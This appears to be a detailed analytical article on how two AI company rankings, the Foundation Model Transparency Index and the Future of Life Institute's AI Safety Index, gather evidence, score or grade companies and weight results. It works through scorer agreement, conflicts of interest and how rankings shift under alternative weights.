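Wan and colleagues report some of the companies' excuses without naming the companies. One did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The work is substantial, since a company has four weeks, or six with an extension, to collect answers from several departments and get approval to publish them. A third company argued that this kind of transparency is not appropriate for developers that focus on business customers, but that is hard to accept when IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all sell mainly to businesses.

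For the six companies that it scored without a company-written report, the team went back to searching company websites, code repositories, technical papers and regulatory filings, and wrote the reports itself. A Chinese-speaking member of the team did an extra search for material on Alibaba and DeepSeek. Wan and colleagues concede that they may still have missed some Chinese material, and that some indicators may assume Western arrangements, for instance in how a company works with its government.

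### Why self-written reports scored higher

In 2025, the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while the six whose reports the team wrote averaged 25. Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. A company writing its own report can include unpublished information that no outsider could have found, and companies that agree to write one may already be more open.

The best evidence that companies disclosed new information comes from the upstream domain, which covers the resources used to build a model. On 59% of upstream indicators, only companies that had written their own reports earned the point, compared with 17% of model indicators and 22% of downstream indicators. Much of this upstream information, such as an organisation chart of the model team, is rarely public until somebody asks for it.

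That 59% is less impressive than it looks, because IBM earned every upstream point. An upstream indicator that all six other reports failed would still fall into this group because of IBM alone. OpenAI, which also wrote its own report, and Anthropic and xAI, whose reports the team wrote, each earned at most three of the 34 upstream points. Writing its own report gives a company a chance to disclose more, but OpenAI made little use of that chance upstream.

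The gap is also wide outside the upstream domain. The percentages that Wan and colleagues give for each domain match the published totals only if they are ratios between the two groups' average scores. If so, companies that wrote their own reports averaged about 14 upstream points, compared with 3.5 for the others. The corresponding averages were about 17 and 10 in the model domain, and 23 and 12 downstream. In points, the downstream gap is as large as the upstream one, even though much of the downstream domain concerns policies that companies publish for their users anyway.

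Wan and colleagues tested whether the companies that wrote their own reports were simply more open than the others. They compared the two groups on six indicators that a company can satisfy only with something outsiders can see, such as open weights or published code, which a search should find no matter who writes the report. Companies that wrote their own reports earned 4.6 of the six points on average, and the others earned 3.5.

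The difference looks small because every company earned two of the six points, for its terms of use and its log of changes to the model. On the remaining four indicators, the self-reporting companies earned about 64% of the available points and the others about 38%. That difference of roughly 27 percentage points is close to the overall gap of 29, which supports the second explanation, though four indicators and 13 companies are too few to settle the matter.

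Three companies account for most of the gap: IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. The other four that wrote their own reports, Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35) and Meta (31), averaged 36.5. Without the top three, the gap shrinks from 29 points to 11.5. This comparison exaggerates their influence because it removes the best performers from only one group, but the medians, 41 and 22, also show a smaller gap than the averages do. Anthropic scored 46, more than any of the four large companies that wrote their own reports, with a report that the team drafted and the company later commented on.

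Wan and colleagues classify the top three companies and Amazon as business-focused, meaning they sell access to their models but have no consumer app. All four wrote their own reports, while none of the six companies with team-written reports is business-focused. Business customers take on some of the risk when they build on a model, so a developer that sells to them has more reason to document it. This makes it impossible to separate the effect on scores of writing a report from the effect of having customers who want one.

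Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Anthropic's score fell by 5 points, similar to the falls for Amazon (2) and Google (6), which still wrote their own reports. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, but the company had also switched from an open flagship model to a closed one.

The evidence suggests that reports raise the scores of companies that already want to disclose more, and do little for the rest. xAI did not necessarily lose 29 points by not writing one. Its score of 14 is still less certain than IBM's 95, because the team may have overlooked something that xAI had published.

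### The AI search agent

To reduce that risk, the team built an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, and had it search for evidence on the same six companies. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 4. For each indicator, it received the definition, the notes and the sample answer, and could make up to ten searches. It could search only websites the team had listed for that company, and it could extract text from long PDF documents. It then returned the evidence it had found, what was missing and a proposed score, but the team ignored the score when using the evidence.

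Team members then compared the agent's findings with the human researchers' and recorded which had found more relevant information on each indicator.

| Company | Indicators on which the agent missed information | Indicators on which the agent found more |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 16 | 16 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 13 |
| DeepSeek | 9 | 11 |
| Midjourney | 4 | 8 |
| Mistral | 6 | 17 |
| xAI | 4 | 13 |
| Average | 8 | 13 |

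The agent did best on the downstream indicators, where it found additional information on almost nine per company. A company's policies on use, security and privacy are often scattered over many web pages, and the agent was good at finding them. On the upstream indicators, it added information on only one indicator for every two companies and missed information on nearly three per company. Wan and colleagues think this is because upstream facts tend to be deep inside a few technical documents that have to be read closely.

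The human researchers' mistakes were mostly things they missed. The agent missed things too, but it also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so experts had to check everything it produced. Wan and colleagues don't report how often this happened or how long the checking took, so it is difficult to say how much work the agent saved. Claude 4 is now an old model, and a newer one would probably do better.

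The team searched for evidence about Anthropic with the same Anthropic model it was scoring. Human researchers decided all the scores, and Anthropic's results were close to the average in both columns, so there is no sign that using the model helped the company.

It is more troubling that careful human researchers missed relevant information on 13 of 100 indicators for the average company. They may have missed more, since the comparison cannot detect information that the agent also missed. Not every missed document would have earned a point, but the 2023 edition relied entirely on manual searches, and some of its zeros were probably mistakes of this kind, like those critics found in the scoring of BLOOM-Z.

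### FLI's evidence sheets and survey

FLI draws on a wider range of sources than the FMTI team, which counts only what companies have said. FLI's staff prefer company documents, but they also use interviews with executives, testimony to governments, benchmark results, assessments by other research groups and news reports. Journalists sometimes uncover practices that a company has not disclosed, but a company that attracts little investigative reporting may look better than it is.

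The staff arrange this material in grading sheets, one set for each of the six domains. For each indicator, the sheets list its scope, the reason for including it and the evidence on each company. The staff also summarise the relevant Chinese regulations, so that reviewers do not judge Chinese companies only by the American and European habit of publishing voluntary policies. In 2026 they added the relevant parts of new state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Evidence collection for the latest edition closed on 3 June 2026, and FLI published the sheets with the results.

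FLI also uses the answers to its 35-question survey, which it emailed to companies on 20 April 2026. Sixteen questions are about whistleblowing, and others are about safety teams. In the latest version, FLI asks for more detail on outside testers, including whether they have financial ties to the company, a role in its governance or a commercial dependence on it. This is a useful addition because a company can truthfully report that outsiders tested its model even if those outsiders get most of their income from the company.

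Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered in 2026. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and xAI failed to respond for the first time since the first edition. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, did not reply to the FMTI team in 2025, so a company that does not respond to one index may still respond to another.

The five companies that answered took the top five places. They averaged about 1.8 grade points, a little under a C, while the other four averaged about 0.6. As with the FMTI, this could be because the answers give reviewers more evidence or because companies with better practices have more to report. Answering did not guarantee a good grade, since Z.ai answered and scored 0.88, just above Alibaba Cloud, which scored 0.87 without answering.

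xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and from a D to an F in the edition for which it didn't respond. FLI does not estimate how much of the fall was due to the missing answers. Its reviewers also had other grounds for a low grade, such as the lack of any procedure linking xAI's danger thresholds to decisions about releasing a model.

### Why neither index can check what companies say

Both indices depend on companies telling the truth. FLI says it cannot independently verify individual claims and must assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. The FMTI team has the same problem. When IBM says its model cost about $10 million to build, the researchers can judge whether the answer is specific enough for a point, but they have no access to IBM's accounts to check it. Companies confirm their reports before publication, which shows only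 that they stand by what they said.

Outsiders can check only a minority of the disclosures. Anyone can download open weights or read published code, and a researcher with the right prompts and software can repeat a safety test. In 2025, however, only AI21 Labs and IBM published enough for others to reproduce their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. For most other subjects, such as energy use or the pay of data workers, an outsider would need access to company records or a supplier's cooperation. A public statement still gives journalists, employees and regulators a specific claim to dispute.

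A company's silence is even harder to interpret than its claims. A company may say nothing about a safeguard because it has none, wants to keep the details secret or hasn't been asked. A zero in the FMTI records the silence but not the reason for it. FLI, however, has to grade the practice itself. It reports finding no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. That could mean xAI has none, but the company also didn't answer the survey that asks about safety teams.

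Companies may have safeguards that they don't disclose, such as measures to protect model weights from theft. Academics who checked companies' promises to the White House found that 11 of the 16 signatories had published nothing on this subject by the end of 2024. In the 2025 FMTI, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their security measures, some for the first time and because the FMTI team had asked. The two groups of companies differ, and some firms may have introduced their measures in the meantime, but at least some of the companies that had published nothing probably already had security measures.

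## How evidence becomes a point or a grade, and who decides

Neither index can verify most of what companies say, so scorers mainly judge whether the available answers are good enough. In the FMTI, members of the research team decide whether each answer meets a written standard. In the AI Safety Index, outside experts read the evidence and grade it by their own judgement.

### How the FMTI team awards a point

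The December 2025 edition required 1,300 scoring decisions, one for each of 100 indicators at each of 13 companies. For each decision, two team members independently scored the company's answer as one or zero. When they disagreed, they discussed the answer until they agreed on a score and a reason for it. The team did this in July and August 2025, then sent drafts with the answers, scores and reasons to every company, including the six whose reports the team had written itself.

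To earn the point for the indicator on computer hardware, a company has to disclose both the type and the amount of the main hardware it used to build its model. AI21 Labs answered that it had used about 1,500 processors, roughly 60% from Nvidia and 40% from Google, and kept the point it had earned a year earlier for exact counts (768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google ones). Meta disclosed that training had taken 7.38 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s, but not how many chips it used, and did not earn the point. Because the indicator is scored yes or no, AI21 Labs lost nothing for giving a less precise answer than the year before, and Meta got no credit for a partial one.

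### How often the scorers agree

The two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the decisions in 2025, according to Wan and colleagues. For the two earlier editions, Bommasani and colleagues report 85.2% and 85.3%.

These percentages overstate how reliable the scoring is, because two people would often agree by chance. If each scorer ignored the answers and awarded points at random 41% of the time, the rate in the final scores, they would still agree in about 52% of cases. Both would award the point in about 17% of cases (0.41 × 0.41), and both would withhold it in about 35% (0.59 × 0.59).

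Cohen's kappa is a standard statistic that corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible beyond chance:

κ = (0.894 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516) ≈ 0.78

A kappa of 0 means that the scorers did no better than chance, and 1 means that they always agreed. By a common rule of thumb, values between 0.6 and 0.8 show substantial agreement. The same calculation for all three editions gives these results:

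| Edition | Decisions | Disagreements | Raw agreement | Average final score | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% | 37 | 53% | 0.68 |
| May 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% | 58 | 51% | 0.70 |
| December 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% | 41 | 52% | 0.78 |

The kappa calculation assumes that both scorers awarded points at the same rate as in the final scores. That rate is slightly too high, because they scored the companies before the companies responded and raised their totals. The initial rate in 2025 was probably between 31% and 35%, which gives a kappa of 0.75 to 0.77. A stricter calculation assumes the scorers already know that IBM discloses a lot and xAI very little. If they guessed using each company's final rate, they would agree by chance about 62% of the time, and kappa would fall to about 0.72.

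Even the lowest of these figures is respectable. The new sample answers probably contributed to the improvement in 2025. Wan and colleagues report that the samples made companies' answers more uniform, and that almost all of IBM's answers copied their format. Two scorers are also unlikely to disagree over an explicit refusal, in which the company says it does not publish the information.

Still, the 138 disagreements average almost 11 per company, and the six companies from Anthropic (46) down to Meta (31) span only 15 points. The discussions that settled those disagreements could therefore have changed the order in the middle of the table.

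High agreement also doesn't mean the scores are right. Two colleagues who interpret an indicator the same way can make the same mistake, and neither can credit a document that the search missed, as happened with BLOOM-Z in 2023.

### What changes after companies see their scores

Companies had a week to give their first response to the 2025 drafts, and many then had long email exchanges and video meetings with the team. On average, they clarified, corrected or otherwise updated their answers on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.7 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points.

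The average gain from the response phase seems to cover only the seven companies that wrote their own reports. Wan and colleagues give it as 9.71 points, which matches 68 points divided among seven companies but no whole number of points divided among all 13. If the average does cover only those seven, they scored about 44 points on average before the response phase and 54 after it. The gain could then account for up to a third of their 29-point lead over the other six. Of those six, only Anthropic and DeepSeek took part in the response phase, and Wan and colleagues do not report how much they gained.

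In 2023, companies had two weeks to object, but their objections could only correct mistakes or settle differences of interpretation, because new disclosures did not count. Since 2024, a company that receives a zero can also publish the missing information.

The 2024 edition gives the best evidence that companies do this, because the team recorded which information was new. Bommasani and colleagues counted 233 new pieces of information from 14 companies, some in the companies' first reports and some in later exchanges. AI21 Labs published the first model card (a standard summary of a model's properties) for its flagship model while the team was preparing the index. Other additions only clarified existing information. Amazon, for example, explained how its rules for users relate to its rules for the model. For 2025, Wan and colleagues do not separate points for new disclosures from points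 for corrected mistakes.

The process also resembles a negotiation, because the draft gives a reason for each zero and a company's staff can find out what is missing and rewrite the answer until it passes. This helps get more information published, but a score then partly measures how much time a company was willing to spend on the index. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that effort makes a considerable difference.

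The team does not seem to have granted companies extra points easily. Companies updated about 19 answers each for a net gain of about 10 points, so many updates did not add a point, although some of these may have concerned answers that already had one. In 2024, several companies assured the team that their data workers earned more than the local minimum wage, and the team published these statements without awarding a point.

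A more serious problem is that a company will object to a zero it doesn't deserve but has no reason to point out a score that is too generous. The team changed a small number of scores itself to apply the same standard to every company, which may have caught some undeserved points. Among companies that respond, mistakes in a company's favour are still more likely to survive than mistakes against it. If a company never responds, a mistaken zero probably stays.

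The response phase does more good than harm. The team publishes the final answers, so the public gets the extra information whatever the company's motive for providing it. But if a company that took part scores ten points higher than one that did not, the difference is weak evidence that the first company was more open before the team contacted it.

### How the Future of Life Institute's panel grades

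FLI's staff sent their grading sheets and the survey answers to the seven reviewers on 3 June 2026. With 37 indicators and nine companies, the sheets had 333 entries, many of them long. For each domain, a reviewer read the evidence and gave each company a single letter grade, rather than scoring the entries separately.

The Future of Life Institute assigned reviewers to domains that matched their expertise, but it does not say how many people graded each domain. It set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could base a governance grade mainly on a company's legal structure while another gave more weight to its treatment of whistleblowers. Reviewers could explain their grades but did not have to. The grading sheets defined each grade in absolute terms, so in principle all the companies could have earned an A, or all could have failed.

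FLI's staff then converted the letters to numbers, averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, and averaged the six domain scores. They published selected comments without names and kept the individual grades confidential.

Confidentiality probably makes reviewers more candid, since most of them work in the same field as the companies. It also makes it harder for a company to pressure a reviewer who graded it harshly. But readers can't tell whether a C means that every reviewer thought the company mediocre or that some gave it an A and others an F. In the governance domain, for example, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies. FLI doesn't report how far apart their grades were. It could publish the number of reviewers and the range of grades for each domain without identifying anyone.

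### How an average becomes a letter

FLI uses the American grade-point scale, on which an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A− 3.7, a B+ 3.3, and so on down to 0 for an F. Each number is the lowest average that earns that letter. A C+ requires 2.3, so OpenAI's average of 2.28 in July 2026 is a C. The text of the full report gives it as a C+ at one point, but the tables, including the one in FLI's two-page summary, show a C.

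FLI could instead have given each company the letter closest to its average. That would have changed six of the nine grades:

| Company | Average | Published grade | Closest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− |
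| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Neither method is wrong, but the choice affects how the results sound. The Future of Life Institute's key findings included that three companies had failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. If it had used the closest letter grade, the same panel judgements would have produced only one failure, Mistral.

The averages are also less precise than their two decimal places suggest. If five reviewers had graded each domain, OpenAI's overall average would have risen by 0.01 if one of them had raised its grade in one domain by one step, say from a C to a C+. Two such changes would have been enough for a C+ overall. Experts can easily differ by one step on the same evidence, so the difference between OpenAI's C and a C+ has little meaning.

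Readers cannot work out the overall average from the published domain grades, because a letter doesn't show how far the domain average was above the grade boundary. For example, OpenAI's six letters average 2.10 when converted back to numbers, but FLI reports 2.28.

### Yes-or-no points compared with expert grades

The main advantage of yes-or-no points is that outsiders can repeat the scoring, as EleutherAI's critics did with BLOOM-Z. Anyone can compare a company's published answer with the indicator's definition and notes and decide whether the answer earns the point.

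Readers can't challenge an FLI grade in the same way. FLI publishes the evidence that the panel saw, so a reader can correct a fact or argue that a grade is too low, but can't trace how the panel reached it. In the governance domain, for instance, Alibaba Cloud got a D− and Z.ai an F, yet FLI gave both companies identical advice, to publish a governance structure and a whistleblowing policy. In its comments, the panel mentions retaliation against a whistleblower at Alibaba but no such incident at Z.ai, which would seem to favour Z.ai. The grading sheets may contain a good reason for Alibaba Cloud's higher grade, but readers have to guess which evidence the panel relied on.

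Expert grades work better when the quality of a practice matters more than whether a company has described it. Anthropic used to promise to pause development unilaterally if its models reached certain danger levels, but now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. An FMTI scorer has no reason to remove the point for risk thresholds as long as the company still discloses them. FLI's reviewers could treat the change as a step backwards, and one of them wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still got the highest grade for its safety framework, a B−, and nobody outside FLI can tell how much the change lowered its grade.

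The two methods suit their subjects reasonably well. Whether a company has disclosed the size of its training data is close to a matter of fact, so asking seven professors would add little. It takes judgement to decide whether a company's plan for controlling a dangerous model is credible, and a checklist would mostly reward companies for mentioning the right topics. But FLI could make its grades easier to check without giving up that judgement. SaferAI's ratings also take expertise, but their published weights let a company see where it lost marks.

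FLI also describes no equivalent of the FMTI's response phase. Companies can supply evidence through the survey, but the published method includes no stage for them to see draft grades and object. This avoids the bargaining that may raise FMTI scores, but it also makes factual mistakes in the grading sheets less likely to be caught before publication.

### What interests the scorers have

The FMTI team controls almost every step of its index. It writes the indicators, chooses the companies, scores the answers and settles its own disagreements, so its members' ties to companies matter. Wan and colleagues publish a statement on each author.

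Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, was one of 13 independent experts who wrote the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which gives him a stake in the Code's reputation. The 2025 paper reports that companies that signed the Code, including one that signed only part of it, scored 11 points higher on average than the others, but says the Code was too recent to have affected the scores. The team also designed some indicators on training data to match the EU's template for public summaries, so companies that comply with the law should find those points easier to earn in future.

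Kevin Klyman, the paper's second author, started a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues state that the team had finalised all the scores before then, that he took no part in the project afterwards, and that Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions. Their timeline puts finalising the scores, writing the paper and releasing it in one stage from September to December, so it doesn't show exactly when the scores became final. Google scored 41, almost exactly the average, which gives no sign of favourable treatment.

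Three other authors have past ties to large AI companies. Percy Liang was a postdoctoral researcher at Google until 2012 and consulted for Microsoft until 2023. He also co-founded Together AI, which the index does not score. Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until 2020, and Shayne Longpre interned at Google in 2022 and 2024. The remaining three report no ties to the companies.

The Stanford centres behind the index also have partnerships with Google and IBM. Wan and colleagues say that these did not affect the results. The IBM partnership deserves the most attention because IBM ranked first. The best safeguard is the published report, because sceptics can check whether IBM's answers meet the standard instead of relying on that assurance, which is much weaker evidence.

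The main interest of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is political. It uses the slogan "Fighting for a human future" on its website, where it asks visitors to take action, and it says it wants the index to create "reputational pressure". Low grades support its argument that companies cannot regulate themselves. FLI's main safeguard is to leave the grading to outside experts, who volunteer their time. But FLI's staff choose the indicators, companies, evidence and experts, and write the summary that most people will read.

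FLI says that it chose the reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest", but it doesn't publish a statement about conflicts for each reviewer, as the FMTI team does for its authors. The biographies in FLI's report mostly list posts and awards. Robert Trager of Oxford University regularly advises industry leaders, according to his biography, which doesn't name their companies. FLI also makes grants, and it doesn't say in the biographies whether any reviewer or their institution has received one.

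Some reviewers are campaigners. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth organisation that advocates AI regulation, and David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on the risks of AI. Unlike a financial interest in one company, strong views of this kind are more likely to lower every company's grades than to change their ranking. An exception is questions such as how companies respond to proposed laws, where an advocate of regulation may have been on the opposite side from some of the companies. FLI acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements and has tried to include people from different fields and countries, among them Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

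Some evidence also comes from people with ties to the companies. Two of the four sets of safety benchmarks in the current harms domain come from the Stanford centre that runs the FMTI and has partnerships with Google and IBM. A third comes from a dashboard co-written by Dan Hendrycks, whom Wan and colleagues list as a contact at xAI. The panel gave xAI an F in that domain, so there is no sign that the connection helped it.

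## How weights produce a rank, and why indices disagree

Once the scorers have settled every point and grade, the makers of an index combine each company's results into one total and rank the companies by it. The ranking depends partly on the weight given to each result, so the same answers can produce a different ranking if the weights change.

### How a weighted total works

Both main indices use a weighted sum:

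S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here S is a company's total score, each x is its result on one item, and each w is that item's weight. The weights add up to 1. In the FMTI, the items are the 100 indicators. Each x is 0 or 1 and each w is 1/100, so the score is the percentage of indicators a company satisfies. In the AI Safety Index, the items are the six domain grades, each with a weight of 1/6.

A topic's weight in the FMTI therefore depends on how many indicators the team wrote about it. The 2025 edition has twelve indicators on how a company acquires its training data and three on how it processes the data. As a result, acquisition counts four times as much as processing, though nobody had to decide that it is four times as important.

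The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses weighting in indices that rank countries. It points out that giving every variable the same weight is still a choice of weights, and can hide a lack of evidence or agreement about what matters most. It describes weights as "essentially value judgements", whatever method is used to set them.

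Overlapping indicators have a similar effect. If two indicators nearly always rise and fall together, they may be measuring one thing, which then gets the weight of both. The FMTI has separate indicators for the energy, carbon emissions and water involved in training a model, and ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing on any of the three. Environmental reporting therefore counts three times for most companies. That isn't necessarily a mistake. The OECD advises against merging indicators just because they are correlated, since they may still describe different things. For example, people living near a data centre in a dry region may care far more about its water use than its carbon emissions.

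### Other ways to set the weights

Index makers who don't want equal weights have several standard alternatives. Statistical methods such as principal components analysis derive weights from the correlations between indicators. They need many cases, and 13 companies are probably too few for 100 indicators. The "benefit of the doubt" method calculates separate weights for each country, giving more weight to what that country does well. Companies would probably like this method, but a ranking is hard to interpret if every company has its own weights.

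Makers can also set weights by polling the public or asking experts. In a budget allocation, each expert distributes a fixed number of points among the indicators. The OECD recommends this for ten to twelve indicators at most, because longer lists overtax the experts. By that limit, the method is unsuitable for the FMTI's 100 indicators but could be used for its three domains, or for the six domains of the AI Safety Index. Some makers give more weight to the most reliable data, but this favours subjects that are easy to measure. In an index of AI companies, it would give more weight to disclosures that outsiders can check, such as published code, and less to the pay of data workers.

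The handbook acknowledges that there is no objective way to choose among these methods. It recommends that index makers explain their choice and test it by dropping indicators, changing the weights or combining the results differently. They can then publish a range of plausible ranks for each company. The two AI indices publish a single total for each company, but with enough detail for readers to run some of these tests themselves.

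### The 2025 FMTI ranking with different weights

Wan and colleagues report the percentage of points each company earned in 15 of the larger groups of indicators, such as computing power, risks and usage data, and each company's average across the 15. Ranking the companies by that average gives each group the same weight, no matter how many indicators it contains. A point in the twelve-indicator group on acquiring data is then worth a third as much as a point in the four-indicator group on basic information about the model.

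The 15 groups cover only 89 of the 100 indicators, leaving out those on data processing, training methods, cost and organisation, and accountability. The middle column of the table counts only the points each company earned on those 89, which separates the effect of dropping indicators from the effect of changing the weights.

| Company | Total score (100 indicators) | Points on the 89 indicators | Average of the 15 percentages |
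|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 84 | 93% |
| Writer | 72 | 64 | 69% |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 58 | 64% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 43 | 52% |
| Google | 41 | 35 | 40% |
| Amazon | 39 | 35 | 42% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 32 | 38% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 27 | 33% |
| Meta | 31 | 31 | 37% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 23 | 29% |
| Mistral | 18 | 17 | 20% |
| Midjourney | 14 | 14 | 16% |
| xAI | 14 | 14 | 17% |

The top four companies keep their places, and so do Alibaba and Mistral near the bottom. xAI and Midjourney remain last, with almost equal scores. In the middle, Amazon moves ahead of Google, and Meta moves ahead of DeepSeek.

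Google's two-point lead over Amazon comes entirely from the 11 missing indicators. On the other 89, the two companies are tied at 35. Amazon then moves ahead because its advantages are mostly in small groups of indicators, such as capabilities and risks, where each point is worth more, while Google's are in larger groups, including data acquisition and model release.

Removing those indicators moves Meta from behind DeepSeek to four points ahead, even with the weights unchanged, because DeepSeek earned five of the 11 points removed and Meta earned none. For these two companies, the choice of indicators matters more than the choice of weights.

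The second method also cuts the upstream domain's share of the total from 34% to 20%, and raises the model domain's share from 30% to 40% and the downstream domain's from 36% to 40%. This helps companies that say little about how they build their models. Anthropic, which earned only three of the 34 upstream points, gains about six percentage points.

Comparing the two rankings is useful because it tests the first against a second set of weights that is about as reasonable. There is no reason to consider the second ranking more correct, since it depends on how the team divided the indicators into groups. If the team had split data acquisition into two groups, that subject would have counted twice as much.

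### Which positions depend on the weights

A more general test is to compare companies in pairs. Only points that one company earned and the other did not can affect which of them ranks higher. Wan and colleagues publish the share of indicators on which each pair of companies received the same score. From these shares and the companies' total scores, readers can calculate how many points each company earned that the other did not.

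| Higher-scoring company | Lower-scoring company | Points only the higher-scoring company earned | Points only the lower-scoring company earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Writer | 25 | 2 |
| Writer | AI21 Labs | 23 | 17 |
| Anthropic | OpenAI | 13 | 2 |
| Google | Amazon | 10 | 8 |
| OpenAI | DeepSeek | 25 | 22 |
| DeepSeek | Meta | 15 | 14 |

IBM's first place is very secure. Writer could pass it only if two indicators together outweighed 25 others. Anthropic leads OpenAI by only 11 points, but that lead is also safe. OpenAI does better on two subjects: it gives a better account of its rewards for people who report flaws, and it has a clearer policy on deleting users' data. It is hard to imagine anyone weighting those two more heavily than 13 others combined.

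Writer's second place is less secure than the first test suggested. Writer earned all nine points on computing power, while AI21 Labs earned two. Without that group of indicators, AI21 Labs would have 64 points and Writer 63. A reader who cares mainly about where training data comes from would also rank AI21 Labs above Writer, because it earned 11 of the 12 points on acquiring data and Writer earned seven.

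OpenAI and DeepSeek have similar totals but have only ten points in common. OpenAI disclosed very little about the resources behind its model, and DeepSeek disclosed nothing the team would accept about how it monitors its model after release or how people use it. If the upstream domain counted double, DeepSeek would move ahead. Their order reflects the team's list of questions more than the companies' overall openness with the public.

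### How much should open weights and training data count?

The best-known complaint about weighting in the FMTI came from four critics writing on EleutherAI's blog in 2023. They considered outside access to a model's weights (its learned numbers) and training data fundamental, because without it outsiders have to take the developer's word for much of what it says. In the first edition, releasing the weights earned one point and giving access to the data earned up to two, so the two subjects the critics cared about most were worth 3 of the 100 points.

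The FMTI team answered that releasing weights helps a developer with six indicators: full access to the model, the procedure for getting access, the ability to send the model questions, and the developer's practices for numbering, changing and retiring versions. The critics checked the scores and found that GPT-4 had earned all of these points except the one for full access, although OpenAI had kept its weights secret. The critics were right that the other five indicators don't reward openness, because a closed model can earn them as easily as an open one.

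The critics also complained that the team asked about some subjects once and others six or seven times. Some questions seemed to be different levels of the same question. For instance, one indicator covered whether a developer tests its model for unintentional harm, and another covered whether outsiders could repeat the test. The team can defend this as a way to give partial credit within a yes-or-no system, since a developer that publishes a repeatable test deserves more credit than one that publishes only a result. But it also gives more weight to subjects with more levels, and the critics objected that the team had never discussed this.

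The share of the score that directly rewards openness hasn't changed much since then. The 2025 edition has one indicator for open weights, one for outside access to the training data, and one for describing the data well enough for others to recreate it. Giving equal weight to the 15 groups would raise these three indicators' share of the total from 3% to a little over 4%.

Releasing a model's weights has more indirect value than the critics allowed, at least in the current edition. Anyone who downloads a model can examine its size and architecture, so its developer has little reason to keep them secret. All five companies with open flagship models earned at least three of the four points for information about the model, while seven of the eight with closed models earned one or none. Releasing the weights therefore probably goes along with three or four points rather than one.

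That may be enough for some readers but not others, because researchers have more use for a model's weights and data than most business customers do. The team could serve both groups by letting readers choose how much each indicator counts on the index's website, which is possible because the score for each indicator is published.

### The AI Safety Index without one of its domains

Existential safety is the most contested domain in the AI Safety Index. It covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Readers who think such systems are far off, or that nobody can yet judge a plan for controlling them, might prefer a ranking that excludes this domain.

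The Future of Life Institute publishes domain results only as letters, so a company's average across the five domains other than existential safety has to be given as a range. Anthropic's overall average of 2.66 means that its six domain averages add up to 15.96. Its D+ for existential safety stands for an average of at least 1.3 and less than 1.7. Subtracting that from 15.96 and dividing by five gives an average between 2.85 and 2.93.

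| Company | Published average | Published grade | Average without existential safety | Grade without existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 2.85–2.93 | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.40–2.48 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 2.15–2.21 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 1.44–1.58 | D+ |

Every company's average rises, and Anthropic and OpenAI each move up one grade, but the order stays the same. Repeating the calculation for each of the other five domains also leaves the top four in the same order. Anthropic had the highest average in every domain except risk assessment, where it and OpenAI both received a C+. With the other five domains weighted equally, OpenAI would rank first only if risk assessment carried more than half of the total weight.

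The order below the top four is less stable. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are only 0.01 apart, so almost any change could reverse their order. xAI, in seventh place, failed the current harms domain, where reviewers cited reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of children on a large scale. Without that domain, xAI would be practically level with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, though few readers would want to leave out harm of that kind.

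An average also lets a good grade in one domain make up for a bad grade in another. The OECD calls this compensability and advises index makers to decide whether they want it. Meta got an F for existential safety but a D+ overall. If each company's overall grade were its lowest domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would have a D+, Google DeepMind would have a D and the other six would fail.

The argument for the stricter rule is that safety measures don't always substitute for one another. Publishing a chatbot's instructions, for example, doesn't make a company better able to control a dangerous model. But under the stricter rule the result would depend entirely on one domain, and for most of these companies the panel found little evidence to assess in that domain. The geometric mean, which the Human Development Index uses, is a compromise for scores above zero, but it wouldn't work well here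 because, if an F counts as zero, a single F would make the overall score zero.

### The scores on the White House commitments

The top company in either index stays first when the weights change, but a different index can reverse the ranking. This happened when researchers scored companies on the promises they had made to the White House.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the promises' wording. The promises cover testing models for dangers, sharing information, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated images and sound, public reporting, research on risks to society, and work on major social problems. Each of the 16 companies earned the point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed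 that it had done what it promised.

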